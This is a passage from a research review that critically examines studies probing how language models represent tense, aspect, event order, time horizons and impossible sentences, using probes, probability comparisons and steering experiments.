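Even if a probe for violated prerequisites beats the word, word-pair and length baselines, the averaged embeddings and the untrained model, works on new events and new markers, and classifies the buried cake as possible, it has learned only to separate two sets of sentences. Many other properties separate them equally well. For example, a reader would object to the impossible sentences, a teacher would correct them, and they fit better in jokes and riddles. The controls rule out only the alternative explanations that someone has thought of. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) warns that such correlated properties make decoding accuracy misleading, and in *Probing the Probes* (2025) classifiers often reached high accuracy on a concept while depending heavily on features that merely accompany it.

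The probe also doesn't show whether the model uses the information. Ravichander and colleagues trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only past-tense sentences so that tense could not help with the task. Probes still recovered tense from the simplest network with 82.2 percent accuracy, compared with 82.4 percent after training on mixed tenses. A good probe score doesn't imply good performance either. *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (2025) trained probes to recover the grammatical structure of sentences from a range of models, and the probes' accuracy did not explain how well those models did on tests of the same grammar.

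## What models' answers and probabilities show

Researchers can learn a good deal about a model without looking at its activations, by grading its answers to questions or comparing the probabilities it gives to words and sentences. Unlike probes, these tests measure what the model does. But outputs also depend on how common a word is, how the question is phrased and whether the model can produce the required format.

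### "Before", "after" and chronological order

In an early test, Pandia and colleagues took the sentences that Politzer-Ahles and colleagues had written for brain recordings, blanked out the connective, and compared the probabilities that eight models gave to "before" and "after". All eight were versions of BERT or its relatives RoBERTa and ALBERT, which use the words on both sides of a blank to fill it. In "___ the campaign finance laws changed, Albert ran for mayor of his city", "after" makes the order of mention match the order of events. If the blank comes between the two clauses, "before" makes them match.

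The models favored "after" at the start of the sentence in 68 to 95 percent of items, but favored "before" in the middle in only 24 to 56 percent. They showed both preferences on 20 to 41 percent of pairs, compared with 25 percent expected by chance, so any preference for chronological order was weak.

This pair score has a flaw, however. "After" means that the laws changed first, wherever it stands in the sentence, so a model that consistently treated the law change as the earlier event would choose "after" both times and fail the pair. The results suggest that the clauses pulled models somewhat toward the same connective in both positions. The smaller BERT favored "after" at the start in 93 percent of items and "before" in the middle in 45 percent. If the two choices were independent, it would show both preferences on about 42 percent of pairs, but it did so on 38 percent. All eight models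 showed both preferences less often than independence would predict. The words in the clauses could explain this as easily as the order of events.

Pandia and colleagues also tested contradictions about time, using items of the form "A and then B, in fact, A ___ B", where "after" contradicts "and then". "After" should be less probable here than in a version with plain "and", where it only corrects the likely assumption that A came first. The models got this right in at most 3 percent of cases, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance. A parallel test replaced "in fact" with "which is to say", so that "before" was redundant after "and then". Most models did just as badly, and the best reached 21 percent. The most likely explanation is that "then" makes any word about time more probable, whether or not it fits.

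Qiu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Are Large Language Models Temporally Grounded?*, looked for a source of chronological preference in text. In a set of annotated news articles, only 56 percent of event pairs appeared in the order in which they happened. They then wrote 100 short series of events in both chronological and reversed order. On average, several models gave the chronological versions slightly higher probabilities. The preference disappeared in a second set of texts that contained "before" or "after".

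That disappearance may be a good sign, because with a connective both versions describe the same sequence of events, and a model has little reason to favor one. Without a connective, reversing the sentences can change the sequence. For example, "Mary got the job. She was very stressed about it" suggests that the stress came after the offer. The mild preference could therefore reflect which sequence of events is more plausible, as well as which order of telling is more common.

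Later models do better on direct questions, but GPT-4o still answered inconsistently on 20.1 percent of question pairs that differed only in whether they used "before" or "after" (Kim and Hwang, 2025, *Counterfactual-Consistency Prompting for Relative Temporal Understanding in Large Language Models*).

### Flashbacks in longer narratives

*Evaluating Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (October 2026) tested whether models can recover the timeline of stories told out of order. For example, a story might describe a job interview and only later reveal that the application had been shortlisted months earlier. Each of the 360 passages came with a list of events, typically 17. The model had to fill in a table giving the relation between each pair of events, chosen from 13 possibilities such as "before", "overlaps" and "during". The tested models were inexpensive (the whole run cost $8.84),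 so the results may understate what the strongest models can do.

In about 24 percent of the before/after pairs, the story tells the later event first. The list of events could also put the later event first, and Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite did badly whenever that happened. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash did better. Among the pairs it answered, it got 91 to 92 percent right when the list, the story or both followed chronological order, and 74 percent when both reversed it. GPT-6-Luna showed the same pattern, falling to 71 percent when both were reversed.

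When models made mistakes on pairs of events narrated in reverse, they usually put the events in the order of narration. DeepSeek, GPT-6-Luna and Gemini did this in 73.9 to 76.5 percent of their wrong answers, but Qwen3.7-Flash did so in only 47.0 percent. Random errors would produce far lower percentages, because there are twelve wrong relations to choose from.

The narration may not have caused all these errors. The list and the narration agree for 93.3 percent of pairs, so an answer that follows one usually follows the other. "Before" is also the correct answer for 60.7 percent of all pairs, so a model that cannot work out the order would often be right by guessing it. DeepSeek, at least, did more than guess "before". It was right more than 90 percent of the time when only the list reversed chronology, and in those cases the correct answer was "after".

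The table has one cell for A's relation to B and another for B's relation to A, so it also shows whether a model contradicts itself. DeepSeek did so on 0.3 percent of the pairs for which it filled both cells, and Qwen on 37.6 percent. A consistent timeline can still put events in the wrong order, and DeepSeek disagreed with the annotators on 24.7 percent of the cells it answered. Some of these disagreements may be annotator errors, since the study did not measure how well human readers agree with one another on the full set of stories.

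### Impossible sentences and unlikely ones

If a model represents impossibility, one might expect it to give impossible sentences lower probabilities than possible ones. *Not quite Sherlock Holmes* (Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues, 2025) tested this with dozens of models trained only to predict text. Its impossible sentences put an object in a role that needs a living being, as in "the cure for the disease was discovered by the stamp", and have nothing to do with time.

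The design separates three properties that usually occur together: whether the event is possible, whether it is typical, and whether the last word is related to the rest of the sentence. The table shows how often models gave the possible sentence the higher probability, across 154 English sentence pairs per comparison. The words are examples of each type.

| Possible ending | Impossible ending | Llama 3.1 8B | Range over all models |
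|---|---|---|---|
| doctor (typical, related) | stamp (unrelated) | 100% | 96–100% |
| doctor (typical, related) | medication (related) | 98% | 86–98% |
| patient (unlikely, related) | stamp (unrelated) | 97% | 87–99% |
| patient (unlikely, related) | medication (related) | 79% | 69–79% |
| guest (unlikely, unrelated) | stamp (unrelated) | 79% | 68–85% |
| guest (unlikely, unrelated) | medication (related) | 31% | 17–43% |

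Every model scored below chance in the last row. The last two rows pair the same possible sentences with impossible ones, and differ only in how related the impossible word is. This change reversed the models' preference in most pairs. On a smaller set of 57 Mandarin pairs, no model scored above 50 percent on the same comparison.

Larger models did not solve the problem. Michaelov and colleagues tested ten sizes of Pythia, a family of models with public versions saved throughout training, and none scored above chance on the hardest comparison at any point in training. The two Gemma 2 models scored 17 and 18 percent, while their predecessors scored 40 and 41 percent. All of these models are older than the current generation. The test also measures only their predictions, so a model could still answer correctly if asked whether a medication can discover a cure.

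### Why probability is a poor measure of possibility

The probability a language model gives a word is an estimate of how often writers would continue that way. For a word w after a context c, Bayes' rule gives

P(w | c) = P(w) · P(c | w) / P(c).

If two sentences differ only in their last word, P(c) cancels when we compare them:

log [P(w₁ | c) / P(w₂ | c)] = log [P(w₁) / P(w₂)] + log [P(c | w₁) / P(c | w₂)].

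The first term on the right compares how common the two words are overall. The second compares how strongly each word is associated with this context. Related words score high on the second term because they occur in texts on the same subject. Neither term measures possibility directly, so it affects the result only to the extent that people avoid writing impossible things. But people also seldom write about guests who discover cures, so the impossible sentence need not be the rarer one.

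The data fit this account. In a regression over the English pairs, Michaelov and colleagues found that models were more often right when the possible word was more frequent, more typical and more closely related to its context. They were more often wrong when the same was true of the impossible word.

The same problem should affect sentences about time. "She served the cake before she insured it" is strange but possible, while "she served the cake before she baked it" is impossible. "Baked" is more common than "insured" and is used more often with cakes, so a model could easily give the impossible sentence the higher probability.

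Reversing the events, as in "she baked the cake before she ate it" and "she ate the cake before she baked it", removes the difference in vocabulary, but the possible sentence now also describes what usually happens. This is like comparing "doctor" with "stamp", which nearly every model gets right, so success would not show that the model distinguishes impossible orders from unusual ones. As with probes, a better test would add sentences that are possible but strange, such as the one about burying the cake.

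### Events that never finish

Sentences can also be about whether an event was completed. "The carpenter was building a gazebo" leaves open whether the carpenter ever built one, but "The athletes were running" implies that they ran, because building a gazebo has a natural endpoint and running does not. Linguists call this contrast the imperfective paradox.

For *The Imperfective Paradox in Large Language Models*, Ma and Miyao (2026) wrote 400 items from 100 verbs of each kind. In each item, the model is given a sentence such as the one about the carpenter and must label a conclusion such as "the carpenter built a gazebo" true, false or unknown. They tested seven models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, all from 2024 or earlier, and told the models to reason as strict logicians.

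For verbs like "build", the correct answer is "unknown", but the seven models answered "true" in 53 to 100 percent of cases, and six of them did so at least 94 percent of the time. For verbs like "run", where "true" is correct, they scored 97 to 100 percent. Those high scores alone don't show that the models understood the grammar, because a program that always printed "true" would score 100 percent on these sentences.

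Ma and Miyao therefore take the share of running sentences that a model correctly answers "true" and subtract the share of building sentences that it wrongly answers "true". A program that always answered "true" would score 0, and a perfect model would score 1. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.00, and Qwen2.5 7B, the best of the seven models, scored 0.44.

The labels come from linguistic theory, and people may be less strict. A listener who hears that someone was building a gazebo last summer may reasonably assume that it now exists. That assumption is no longer reasonable when the text says that a storm destroyed the frame before the roof was on, yet the models answered "true" on 46 to 75 percent of such interrupted items. These items are labeled "false", but "unknown" is defensible because the carpenter could have started again, so the rate of "true" answers is a fairer measure here than accuracy.

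Size helped within the Qwen2.5 family. The 1.5-billion-parameter model answered "true" to every uninterrupted building sentence, while the 32-billion model correctly answered "unknown" to 91 percent of them and scored 0.83 on the combined measure. The 72-billion model scored slightly lower, at 0.81.

Changing the prompt often replaced one error with another. When Ma and Miyao asked Llama 3.1 8B to imagine three ways the event might be interrupted, its accuracy on sentences about building with no interruption rose from 2 to 97 percent. But its accuracy on sentences about running fell from 98 percent to zero, because the model went from accepting nearly every event as complete to accepting almost none.

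### The year a model states and the year its verbs imply

Two outputs of the same model can also give different current years. The August 2026 study *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* asks a model for the current year. It also gives the model the start of a sentence, such as "In 1960 there", to see which verb it predicts. The current year implied by these predictions is the first year for which "is", "are" and "will" together are more probable than "was" and "were".

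In 13 models that had only been trained to predict text, the implied year was on average 0.85 years from the end of the training data. A model could do this without representing the present. The researchers counted how often each verb followed "In [year] there" in a sample of the text used in the last stage of training OLMo 2, an open model. In these counts, the switch from past to present and future forms comes in 2024. The two OLMo 2 models they tested switched in 2023 and 2024.

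The researchers then changed the current year stated in the system prompt, the instructions that come before a conversation, trying every year from 1900 to 2250. Their main model was a 1-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2 that they had trained further on conversations with a year in the system prompt. It stated the year in the prompt correctly 94.6 percent of the time, but its verb tenses implied that year only 1.7 percent of the time. With 1988 in the prompt, for example, it gave the year as 1988, but its verb tenses implied 2022. It would therefore treat 2005 as the past while saying that the year was 1988, making its answers inconsistent with each other.

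The gap between how often a model states the right year and how often it implies it varies widely between models. Qwen3.5 27B always stated the year in the prompt and implied it for 53.3 percent of the target years. The 4-billion-parameter version also always stated the right year but implied it for only 0.6 percent. Gemma 3 4B instead implied the right year more often than it stated it, at 39.9 percent against 23.1 percent. Researchers who each used only one of these measures could therefore reach opposite conclusions about whether a model had taken in the new date.

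### What a wrong answer leaves open

A model can give a wrong answer because it lacks the information, because it has the information but doesn't use it, or because it makes a mistake in writing the answer down. The narrative study has a clear example of the last. Its original scoring rules treated a row of the table as entirely blank if it had one symbol too many or too few. DeepSeek lost 40 percent of its cells, mostly to such rows, and its overall accuracy was 45 percent. Always answering "before" would have scored 61 percent. When the researchers recovered the cells whose position was clear despite the miscount, DeepSeek matched that baseline, so much of its apparent difficulty with reasoning about time came from miscounting columns.

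It is harder to show that a model has information it doesn't use, but changing the prompt can provide evidence. When Ma and Miyao explained the difference between the two kinds of event in the prompt, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy rose from 2 to 36 percent on the uninterrupted building sentences and barely changed on the running sentences, from 98 to 99 percent. The explanation supplied the rule, but the model still had to classify the event each verb described. It must therefore already have had some of the information needed to do so, even though its original answers didn't reflect it.

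Ma and Miyao argue that models encode the difference between "was building" and "built", but that a bias toward treating actions as completed overrides it. They compared BERT's vectors for the two forms and found them slightly less alike for verbs of creation, such as "build", than for verbs of motion, such as "cross", even though the tested models made more errors on creation verbs. If confusion between the two forms caused the errors, we would expect the vectors to be more alike for creation verbs.

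This is weak support for their claim. BERT was not one of the seven models, so its vectors do not show what those models encode. "Was building" and "built" are also different words, so their vectors would differ even in a model that did not represent completion. The correlation between similarity and error is based on only four classes of verb (r = −0.93, p = 0.07). The models' answers cannot confirm or refute the claim either, because a model that represents a distinction but does not use it gives the same answers as one that never represented it. Distinguishing these cases requires activations from the models that gave the answers.

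## Probes trained on tense and time expressions

A probe that separates past sentences from future ones may be detecting only "-ed" and "will". To show that it detects when an event happens, a researcher has to remove the obvious markers and test whether the probe still works. Some studies remove adverbs such as "yesterday" but keep the verb forms. Others remove every time word and leave only activities that usually take a short or a long time.

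### Tense as a property of words

Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025), in *Steering Language Models in Multi-Token Generation*, probed Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B for the tense and aspect of English verbs. Aspect is how a sentence presents the course of an event. "She was driving" and "she had driven" are both past tense, but the first presents the drive as ongoing and the second as complete. Three tenses and four aspects give twelve combinations. The training sentences each had a single verb and came from an annotated corpus, and GPT-4o wrote extra examples of the rarer combinations.

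The best probes reached an F1 score of 1.0 for tense, 0.98 for aspect and 0.92 to 0.93 for the twelve combinations of the two. F1, which has a maximum of 1.0, combines the share of a class's sentences that a probe finds with the share of its labels for that class that are correct.

The probes for tense and aspect already scored above 0.90 at the embedding layer, before the models did any processing. Klerings and colleagues represented each sentence as the sum of its token vectors divided by the square root of the number of tokens. At the embedding layer this sum is only a bag of words, so combining the words in later layers added less than 0.10 to the tense and aspect scores.

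Klerings and colleagues leave open whether "he was" and "yesterday" share a representation of past time. Sentences whose verb tense doesn't match the time they describe would help to settle this. "Tomorrow I leave for Paris", which they mention as a borderline case, has a present-tense verb but describes a future event. If a probe trained on sentences without adverbs classifies it as present, the probe is detecting the verb form. If the probe classifies it as future, the activations must link "tomorrow" with "will", though perhaps only because the two words have similar vectors.

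### Tense and aspect as directions

Klerings and colleagues also computed a direction in activation space for each tense and each aspect. If m is the average activation for past-tense sentences, say, and C is the covariance of those activations, the direction is

d = C⁺m / ‖C⁺m‖,

where C⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of C. Multiplying by C⁺ gives less weight to directions in which past-tense sentences differ from one another. Subtracting the past direction from the future one gives a tense axis, and subtracting the perfect ("has driven") from the progressive ("is driving") gives an aspect axis.

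The cosine between the two axes in Llama was 0.02, where 0 means a right angle and 1 means the same direction. The average over all such pairs was 0.045 in Llama and 0.118 in Qwen. Klerings and colleagues conclude that the models represent tense and aspect largely independently, as grammarians do.

A cosine of 0.02 between the tense and aspect directions shows that the two properties don't share a direction, but two unrelated properties would probably give a similar value. Almost any two directions are nearly perpendicular in a space with thousands of dimensions. Llama's activations have 4,096, so the cosine between two random directions is typically about 1/√4096, or 0.016.

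Steering tests whether the axes also have separate effects. At each new token, it adds a direction d to the activations h, giving h + αd, where α sets the strength. When the prompt asked for any sentence, steering produced the desired tense in 94 percent of Llama's outputs and 96 percent of Qwen's, and the desired aspect in 66 and 51 percent. Success was lower when the model had to repeat or transform a given sentence, ranging from 18 percent for aspect to 73 percent for tense in the best configurations.

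However, the effects were not separate. On average, the target property changed and the other stayed the same in less than 50 percent of outputs. The subject matter often changed too. When asked for a single sentence, Llama wrote about a sunset over the ocean without steering, but about a 25-year-old vegetarian when steered toward the present tense. The direction may encode both the tense and the kinds of text in which it is common.

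### Removing the adverbs

In *TenseLoC*, Tumurchuluun, Al Ghussin and colleagues (2025) studied tense in Llama 3.1 8B across English, German, French, Italian, Portuguese, Spanish, Hindi and Thai. They extracted simple clauses from annotated corpora and used conjugation software and hand-written rules to put each one in the past, present and future. Every sentence has two versions, such as "We lacked sufficient information of an investigation" and the same sentence with "Yesterday" in front. The dataset has 18,580 training and 4,646 test examples.

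The probes used the activation at the main verb, leaving out auxiliaries such as "will", and were trained on the sentences without adverbs. They could recover tense from the early layers onward, but with a stronger penalty on their weights, they could recover it only in later layers.

Tumurchuluun and colleagues argue that the model represents tense internally rather than relying on surface cues, because their effects persist without adverbs. But the verb is itself a surface cue. "Lacked" and "lack" are different words, so a probe that reads the activation at the verb can use that difference to distinguish the tenses. Only the contrast between "we lack" and "we will lack" requires context, since the main verb is "lack" in both, and even there the model only has to carry "will" forward by one token.

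Transfer between languages is better evidence, because a probe trained on English endings has not learned any Hindi ones. Probes trained on one language worked best on others in the same family, and Spanish, Italian and Portuguese transferred well to one another. When Tumurchuluun and colleagues trained probes on seven languages and tested them on the eighth, the probes beat chance on most languages and did best on the past tense. But they stayed near chance on the present and future in Thai, which indicates time with particles and adverbs instead of verb forms. Probes that detect when events happen should still work in Thai, so this result suggests that the probes detect verb forms, although the model may just be worse at Thai.

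The study also used causal tracing, which damages a model's input and then repairs one internal activation at a time to see which repair brings the original output back. The prompt was a full sentence followed by the same sentence cut off before its last verb, for example "Lily the cat relaxed on the mat and she ate an apple" and then "Lily the cat relaxed on the mat and she". The model normally continues with "ate". Tumurchuluun and colleagues added noise to the embeddings of the verbs, restored the clean activation at one layer, and measured the recovery

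Δp = p(restored) − p(damaged),

where p is the probability of the correct verb. Recovery from the output of the attention component peaked around layer 16 of 32.

This locates something the model needs to produce the verb, but what it locates may not be tense. The answer "ate" appears in the previous line of the prompt, so the model can copy it. In the paper's example, the noise changed the output from "ate" to "is", which changes the verb as well as the tense. Restoring layer 16 may therefore restore the copied word. A version of the prompt with an extra sentence in another tense comes closer to isolating tense, because the noise changed "ate" to "eats" in that version.

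To steer the model's choice of tense, Tumurchuluun and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to represent each activation with a few active features out of many. They looked for features linked to each tense at layers 15 and 16, then multiplied them by up to 5 while the model answered multiple-choice questions such as "Yesterday, the dog ___ at the mailman", with "barks", "barked" and "will bark" as options. The best settings raised accuracy on present-tense questions from 39 to 50 percent and on future-tense questions from 76 to 87 percent.

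All these questions contain a time cue, so the results do not show that steering works without adverbs. The effect is also not specific to tense. Amplifying the "past" features at layer 15 raised accuracy by 3 points on past-tense questions and by 9 points on future-tense questions. This is because every feature Tumurchuluun and colleagues chose for the past is also on their list for the future. They selected features by whether they improved accuracy on 30 practice questions per tense, so some of these features may help the model match a verb to an adverb, or answer multiple-choice questions, whatever the tense.

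English features also helped with German questions about the past and present, but not the future.

### Removing every time word

Gupta and Shenk (2026), in *Time in the Residual Stream*, also excluded the verb forms. They studied time horizons, meaning whether a sentence concerns the near or distant future, in seven models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. A larger model, Qwen3 32B, wrote the sentences in two separate corpora covering personal finance, health, careers, software and geopolitics.

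In the explicit corpus, a neutral sentence gets one time phrase at its beginning or end. "The household should allocate funds to emergency savings" becomes short-horizon with "this afternoon" and long-horizon with "in five years". The generator could use seven short-horizon phrases and six long-horizon ones. In about 97 percent of cases, removing the phrase restores the exact neutral sentence.

The implicit corpus has no such phrases. The instructions for writing its sentences banned a long list of time words, from "now" and "year" to "temporary" and "ongoing", and required the activity itself to imply the time horizon. Activities in the short class should typically take less than a week, and those in the long class more than a year. For example, "The household is covering seasonal utility costs" counts as short, and "The household is developing a tax-optimized estate plan" counts as long.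 After Gupta and Shenk removed duplicates, 7,469 explicit and 6,397 implicit sets remained, each with one short-horizon and one long-horizon sentence.

They first asked the models to label every sentence "short" or "long" after two worked examples. Then they trained a probe at each layer on the same distinction. The table gives the accuracy of the models' answers and of the best probe, with that probe's depth in the network in brackets, from 0 at the input to 1 at the output.

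| Model | Answers, explicit | Answers, implicit | Probe, explicit | Probe, implicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 85.8% | 75.2% | 98.8% (0.18) | 99.0% (0.39) |
| Qwen3 4B | 92.4% | 89.4% | 99.0% (0.33) | 99.3% (0.39) |
| Qwen3 8B | 94.3% | 89.2% | 99.0% (0.31) | 99.1% (0.58) |
| Qwen3 14B | 92.0% | 88.9% | 98.9% (0.08) | 99.4% (0.53) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 94.8% | 87.2% | 99.2% (0.28) | 99.5% (0.31) |
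| Gemma 2 2B | 87.2% | 70.4% | 98.9% (0.04) | 99.1% (0.38) |
| Pythia 12B | 62.7% | 69.7% | 99.0% (0.14) | 98.9% (0.33) |

Probes trained on shuffled labels scored between 49.4 and 50.5 percent on average, and projecting the activations onto a random direction gave 48.0 to 53.1 percent. These controls rule out chance as an explanation for the results of the probes trained on the real labels, but those probes could still be detecting a pattern in the wording.

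On the explicit corpus, a lookup table of the thirteen phrases would do at least as well as any probe. The phrases appear in 98.6 percent of the sentences that Qwen3 32B wrote, so a table that guessed on the rest would score about 99.3 percent.

The implicit corpus is harder to judge because Gupta and Shenk did not train a classifier on the text alone, but one would probably do well. Words for activities, such as "portfolio", "PhD" and "migrating", may indicate the time horizon nearly as reliably as "in a decade". The instructions also told the generator to contrast incident response with system design, and acute care with preventative care, so short-term and long-term sentences differ in topic. The ban on time words was imperfect too. The sample sentence above contains "seasonal", and one of the examples given to the generator mentions "this month's credit-card balance", although "month"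 was on the banned list.

The models' own answers support the same conclusion. Six of the seven models were less accurate on the implicit sentences than on the explicit ones, by up to 17 points. If a probe depended on the inference the model makes, it should also be less accurate on the implicit sentences, but the probes for those six models scored slightly higher on them. Gemma's answers were right 70.4 percent of the time, and its best probe was right 99.1 percent of the time. Gemma may hold information that it doesn't use in its answers. But Gemma also had only two labeled examples, while the probe had thousands from which to learn what Qwen3 32B tends to write when asked for a long horizon.

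A stronger test would reuse words from the training sentences to describe activities with the opposite time horizon. For example, "the engineer is pursuing a PhD" has a long horizon, while "the engineer is printing a PhD application" has a short one. Researchers could also train the probe on four of the five subject areas and test it on the fifth, so that patterns specific to retirement portfolios, for instance, would not help it classify sentences about heart patients.

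Gupta and Shenk rely more on depth for their argument. In all seven models, the best probe for explicit sentences was closer to the input than the best probe for implicit ones. They explain that a probe can use an explicit time phrase immediately, but in an implicit sentence the model must first infer a time horizon from what it knows about the activity. Another measure fits this pattern. Along the probe's direction, short and long implicit sentences overlap more near the input and separate by the middle of the network, while explicit ones are well separated almost from the start.

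But the model may need those layers to combine words rather than to reason about time. "Tax-optimized estate plan" takes several tokens, and the probe reads the last token of the sentence, so the model has to combine the words and carry the result there. The explicit phrase, by contrast, is often right next to that token. Accuracy was also close to its ceiling at most layers, so small differences determine where it peaks.

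### From activities to dates

Gupta and Shenk don't report testing whether a probe trained on the implicit corpus, which describes activities and bans explicit phrases such as "in five years", also works on those phrases. A probe that did couldn't depend on particular words. They instead compared which model components matter in each corpus. For each one, they copied the activation of every attention head and feed-forward block, one at a time, from a long-horizon run into a short-horizon run, and kept the components that changed the output by more than a threshold. In six of the seven models, between 71 and 86 percent of the components kept for at least one corpus were kept for both.

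This overlap is weak evidence of a shared representation of time. In every model but Gemma, 72 to 100 percent of the feed-forward blocks passed the threshold, so the two lists would share many blocks even if the model processed the corpora differently.

Even if a probe transferred between the two corpora, that wouldn't show what they have in common. As with new connectives, similar word vectors might be enough for a probe to transfer, so averaged embeddings would need the same test. The labels also differ somewhat in meaning. In Gupta and Shenk's explicit corpus they describe when something happens, and in the implicit corpus how long it takes. A task scheduled for five years from now may take only an afternoon. A direction that covered both might represent long-term planning as opposed to urgent work. This reading fits a result from Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal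 Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*. When they steered a version of Qwen3 4B toward long horizons, its open-ended answers moved from dealing with emergencies to discussing strategy.

### Circles, lines and clusters

Using many dates or durations lets researchers study how the activations are arranged, whereas two classes can show only that a probe separates short from long. Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2026), in *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, developed a way to compare possible shapes for this arrangement. They gave models three statements such as "Alice was born on the 16th of May", followed by a question about who was oldest or who was born in summer.

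To test whether dates form a circle, they number the days of the year from 0 to 1 and compute how far apart each pair would be on a circle. If two dates differ by δ, the distance is

d = 2 sin(π · min(δ, 1 − δ)),

which makes late December and early January neighbors. They then look for a linear map W from activations to a few dimensions that reproduces these distances. On held-out sentences, they measure the remaining mismatch, called stress:

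S = Σ(‖Wxᵢ − Wxⱼ‖ − dᵢⱼ)² / Σdᵢⱼ².

Repeating this for lines, semicircles and clusters shows which shape fits best. In nearly all the models tested, dates formed a circle and seasons formed clusters. Durations formed a line with logarithmic spacing, so a day and a week were about as far apart as a month and half a year.

Gupta and Shenk found a similar spacing with sentences about awaited events. The sentences differed only in a time phrase, which ranged from "tomorrow" to "in five hundred years". The position of each phrase along the probe's direction was close to a · log(days) + b. Averaged over layers, this formula explained 90 to 95 percent of the variation. Gupta and Shenk compare it to the Weber–Fechner law in psychology, according to which people perceive many quantities on a logarithmic scale.

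Neither study's data can easily distinguish a logarithmic scale from a simple ranking. The ten phrases are spaced roughly logarithmically, and their rank from 1 to 10 correlates with the logarithm of the number of days at about 0.99. Gupta and Shenk also fit a ranking, and the logarithm fit better in all seven models, but by less than the margin they require for a decisive result. Tiblias and colleagues note that their labels have the same logarithmic spacing, so the compression may come from the dataset.

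There is also a simpler source for such shapes. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, found the circle of months and the curve of years in word2vec, an older method that gives each word one fixed vector based on the words it appears near. If two months i and j occur near each other with probability Pᵢⱼ, and individually with probabilities Pᵢ and Pⱼ, the training depends on approximately

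log(Pᵢⱼ / PᵢPⱼ).

Karkada and colleagues prove that if this number depends only on how many months apart i and j are, which is roughly true of English text, the main components of the vectors are waves. For month number m, the slowest pair of waves is proportional to cos(2πm/12) and sin(2πm/12), the coordinates of a point on a circle. The circle persisted when they removed every sentence that mentions two months, because many other words also vary with the time of year. A linear probe could also read the year from these vectors.

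A circle of dates or a line of years can be part of what a language model stores about individual words, such as "May". It doesn't show that the model has inferred anything from a sentence, since word2vec produces the same shapes without interpreting sentences.

After the same three statements about birthdays, Tiblias and colleagues found a circle at the end of a prompt asking who was the oldest, and season clusters at the end of one asking who was born in summer. This dependence on the question looks like stronger evidence that the model infers seasons from dates, but the word "summer" a few tokens earlier could produce the clusters by itself, because the correct person is always someone born in the season that the question names. Qwen2.5 3B's accuracy supports this second explanation. The model had some of the cleanest season clusters of any tested but answered 26 percent of the questions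 correctly, when choosing among the three names at random would give 33 percent.

Tiblias and colleagues also added noise to the first layer at the end of the date. Noise in two dimensions of the subspace they found reduced accuracy, while noise in a random subspace had no detectable effect unless it covered about 100 dimensions or more. The model therefore uses the information in that subspace. At the first layer, though, that information may be little more than the month named in the text, which a model could need without using the circle.

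*What Really Controls Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) compared models on date arithmetic, time zones and the order of events. In widely used languages, models that represented dates along a straighter line were more accurate, and the year was usually the most predictive part of the date. Representations of days and months depended more on the language and the date format.

### Representing a horizon and using it

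Gupta and Shenk asked whether the attention heads that represent the time horizon are also the ones that affect the output. They ranked the heads by how accurately a probe could read the horizon from them, and separately by how much patching a head or switching it off changed the output. The two kinds of ranking correlated only weakly (0.04 to 0.31). For explicit sentences, the ten most readable heads and the ten most influential did not overlap in six of the seven models.

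Only the weak correlations are informative here. The models have between 208 and 1,600 heads, so two random lists of ten would share less than half a head on average. Almost every head also carries information about the horizon, and a probe could read it from a typical head with 93 to 98 percent accuracy, so being among the ten most readable heads means little.

They also changed the horizon in the whole residual stream. If d is the difference between the average long-horizon and short-horizon activations, scaled to length 1, the intervention is

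h′ = h_short + [(h_long − h_short) · d] d,

which copies only the position along that line and leaves everything else alone. This changed the output of six models but had almost no effect on Llama, where copying the entire activation worked normally. Gupta and Shenk say that Llama may represent the horizon along a different direction, or that the run may have had a technical fault.

Their steering experiments worked in nearly every case, as measured by a probe at the final layer. This shows that the change survives the remaining layers, but not that it affects what the model writes. Rios-Sialer and colleagues measured the model's choices. Steering at layer 22 raised the relative odds of the model preferring a long-term completion to a short-term one by a factor of about 3.4. At layer 26, where their probes were most accurate (99.2 percent), steering had only a weak effect.

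The same model failed a simple test of consistency about time. Rios-Sialer and colleagues offered it $20,000 in six months or at least $100,000 in ten years, and gave it a deadline of one to five years. Only the smaller sum could arrive before the deadline, but the model chose the larger one 47 to 53 percent of the time, depending mainly on the order of the options. Yet its activations ordered time horizons from seconds to centuries. Of the 30 models tested, only the strongest commercial ones, including several Claude models and GPT-5.4, chose consistently at least 95 percent of the time.

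## Probes trained on impossible and inconsistent sentences

Researchers have trained probes to detect from a model's activations whether a sentence describes something impossible, such as a drink chilled with fire, a square circle or a vegetarian ordering a cheeseburger. Several of these probes work well on new sentences. But most of the impossible sentences break a law of nature, a definition or a rule about what a verb can apply to. No published study appears to have trained a probe on sentences whose events happen in an impossible order, so these results are only indirect evidence about how models represent temporal order.

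Impossible sentences also tend to be improbable and to sound odd. A probe that picks them out may be detecting any of these properties.

### Four degrees of possibility

The broadest study of this kind, by Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Is This Just Fantasy?*, sorts sentences into four categories.

| Category | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Probable | possible and commonplace | Someone chilled a drink using ice. |
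| Improbable | possible but unusual | Someone chilled a drink using snow. |
| Impossible | breaks a law of nature | Someone chilled a drink using fire. |
| Inconceivable | makes no sense under any laws of nature | Someone chilled a drink using yesterday. |

The last example fails because "yesterday" refers to a day, and a day cannot chill a drink. Replacing "yesterday" with "a sigh" would fail for the same reason, so the error is unrelated to when anything happened, even though the sentence contains a temporal marker.

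Michaelov and colleagues used different labels. They described a stamp discovering a cure as impossible, but under the scheme in the table it is inconceivable, because "discover" needs a living subject.

The sentences used to build the probes come from a dataset that Jennifer Hu, Felix Sosa and Tomer Ullman wrote for research on human judgments. The dataset has minimal pairs for every combination of categories. Its impossible sentences break physical laws ("Someone baked a cake inside a freezer"), and its inconceivable ones put an abstract noun where the verb needs a physical thing ("inside a sigh"). Hu, Sosa and Ullman estimated that sentences from all four categories are about equally frequent in ordinary text, so a probe that detected only a sentence's rarity should not distinguish the categories well.

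### Subtracting one category from another

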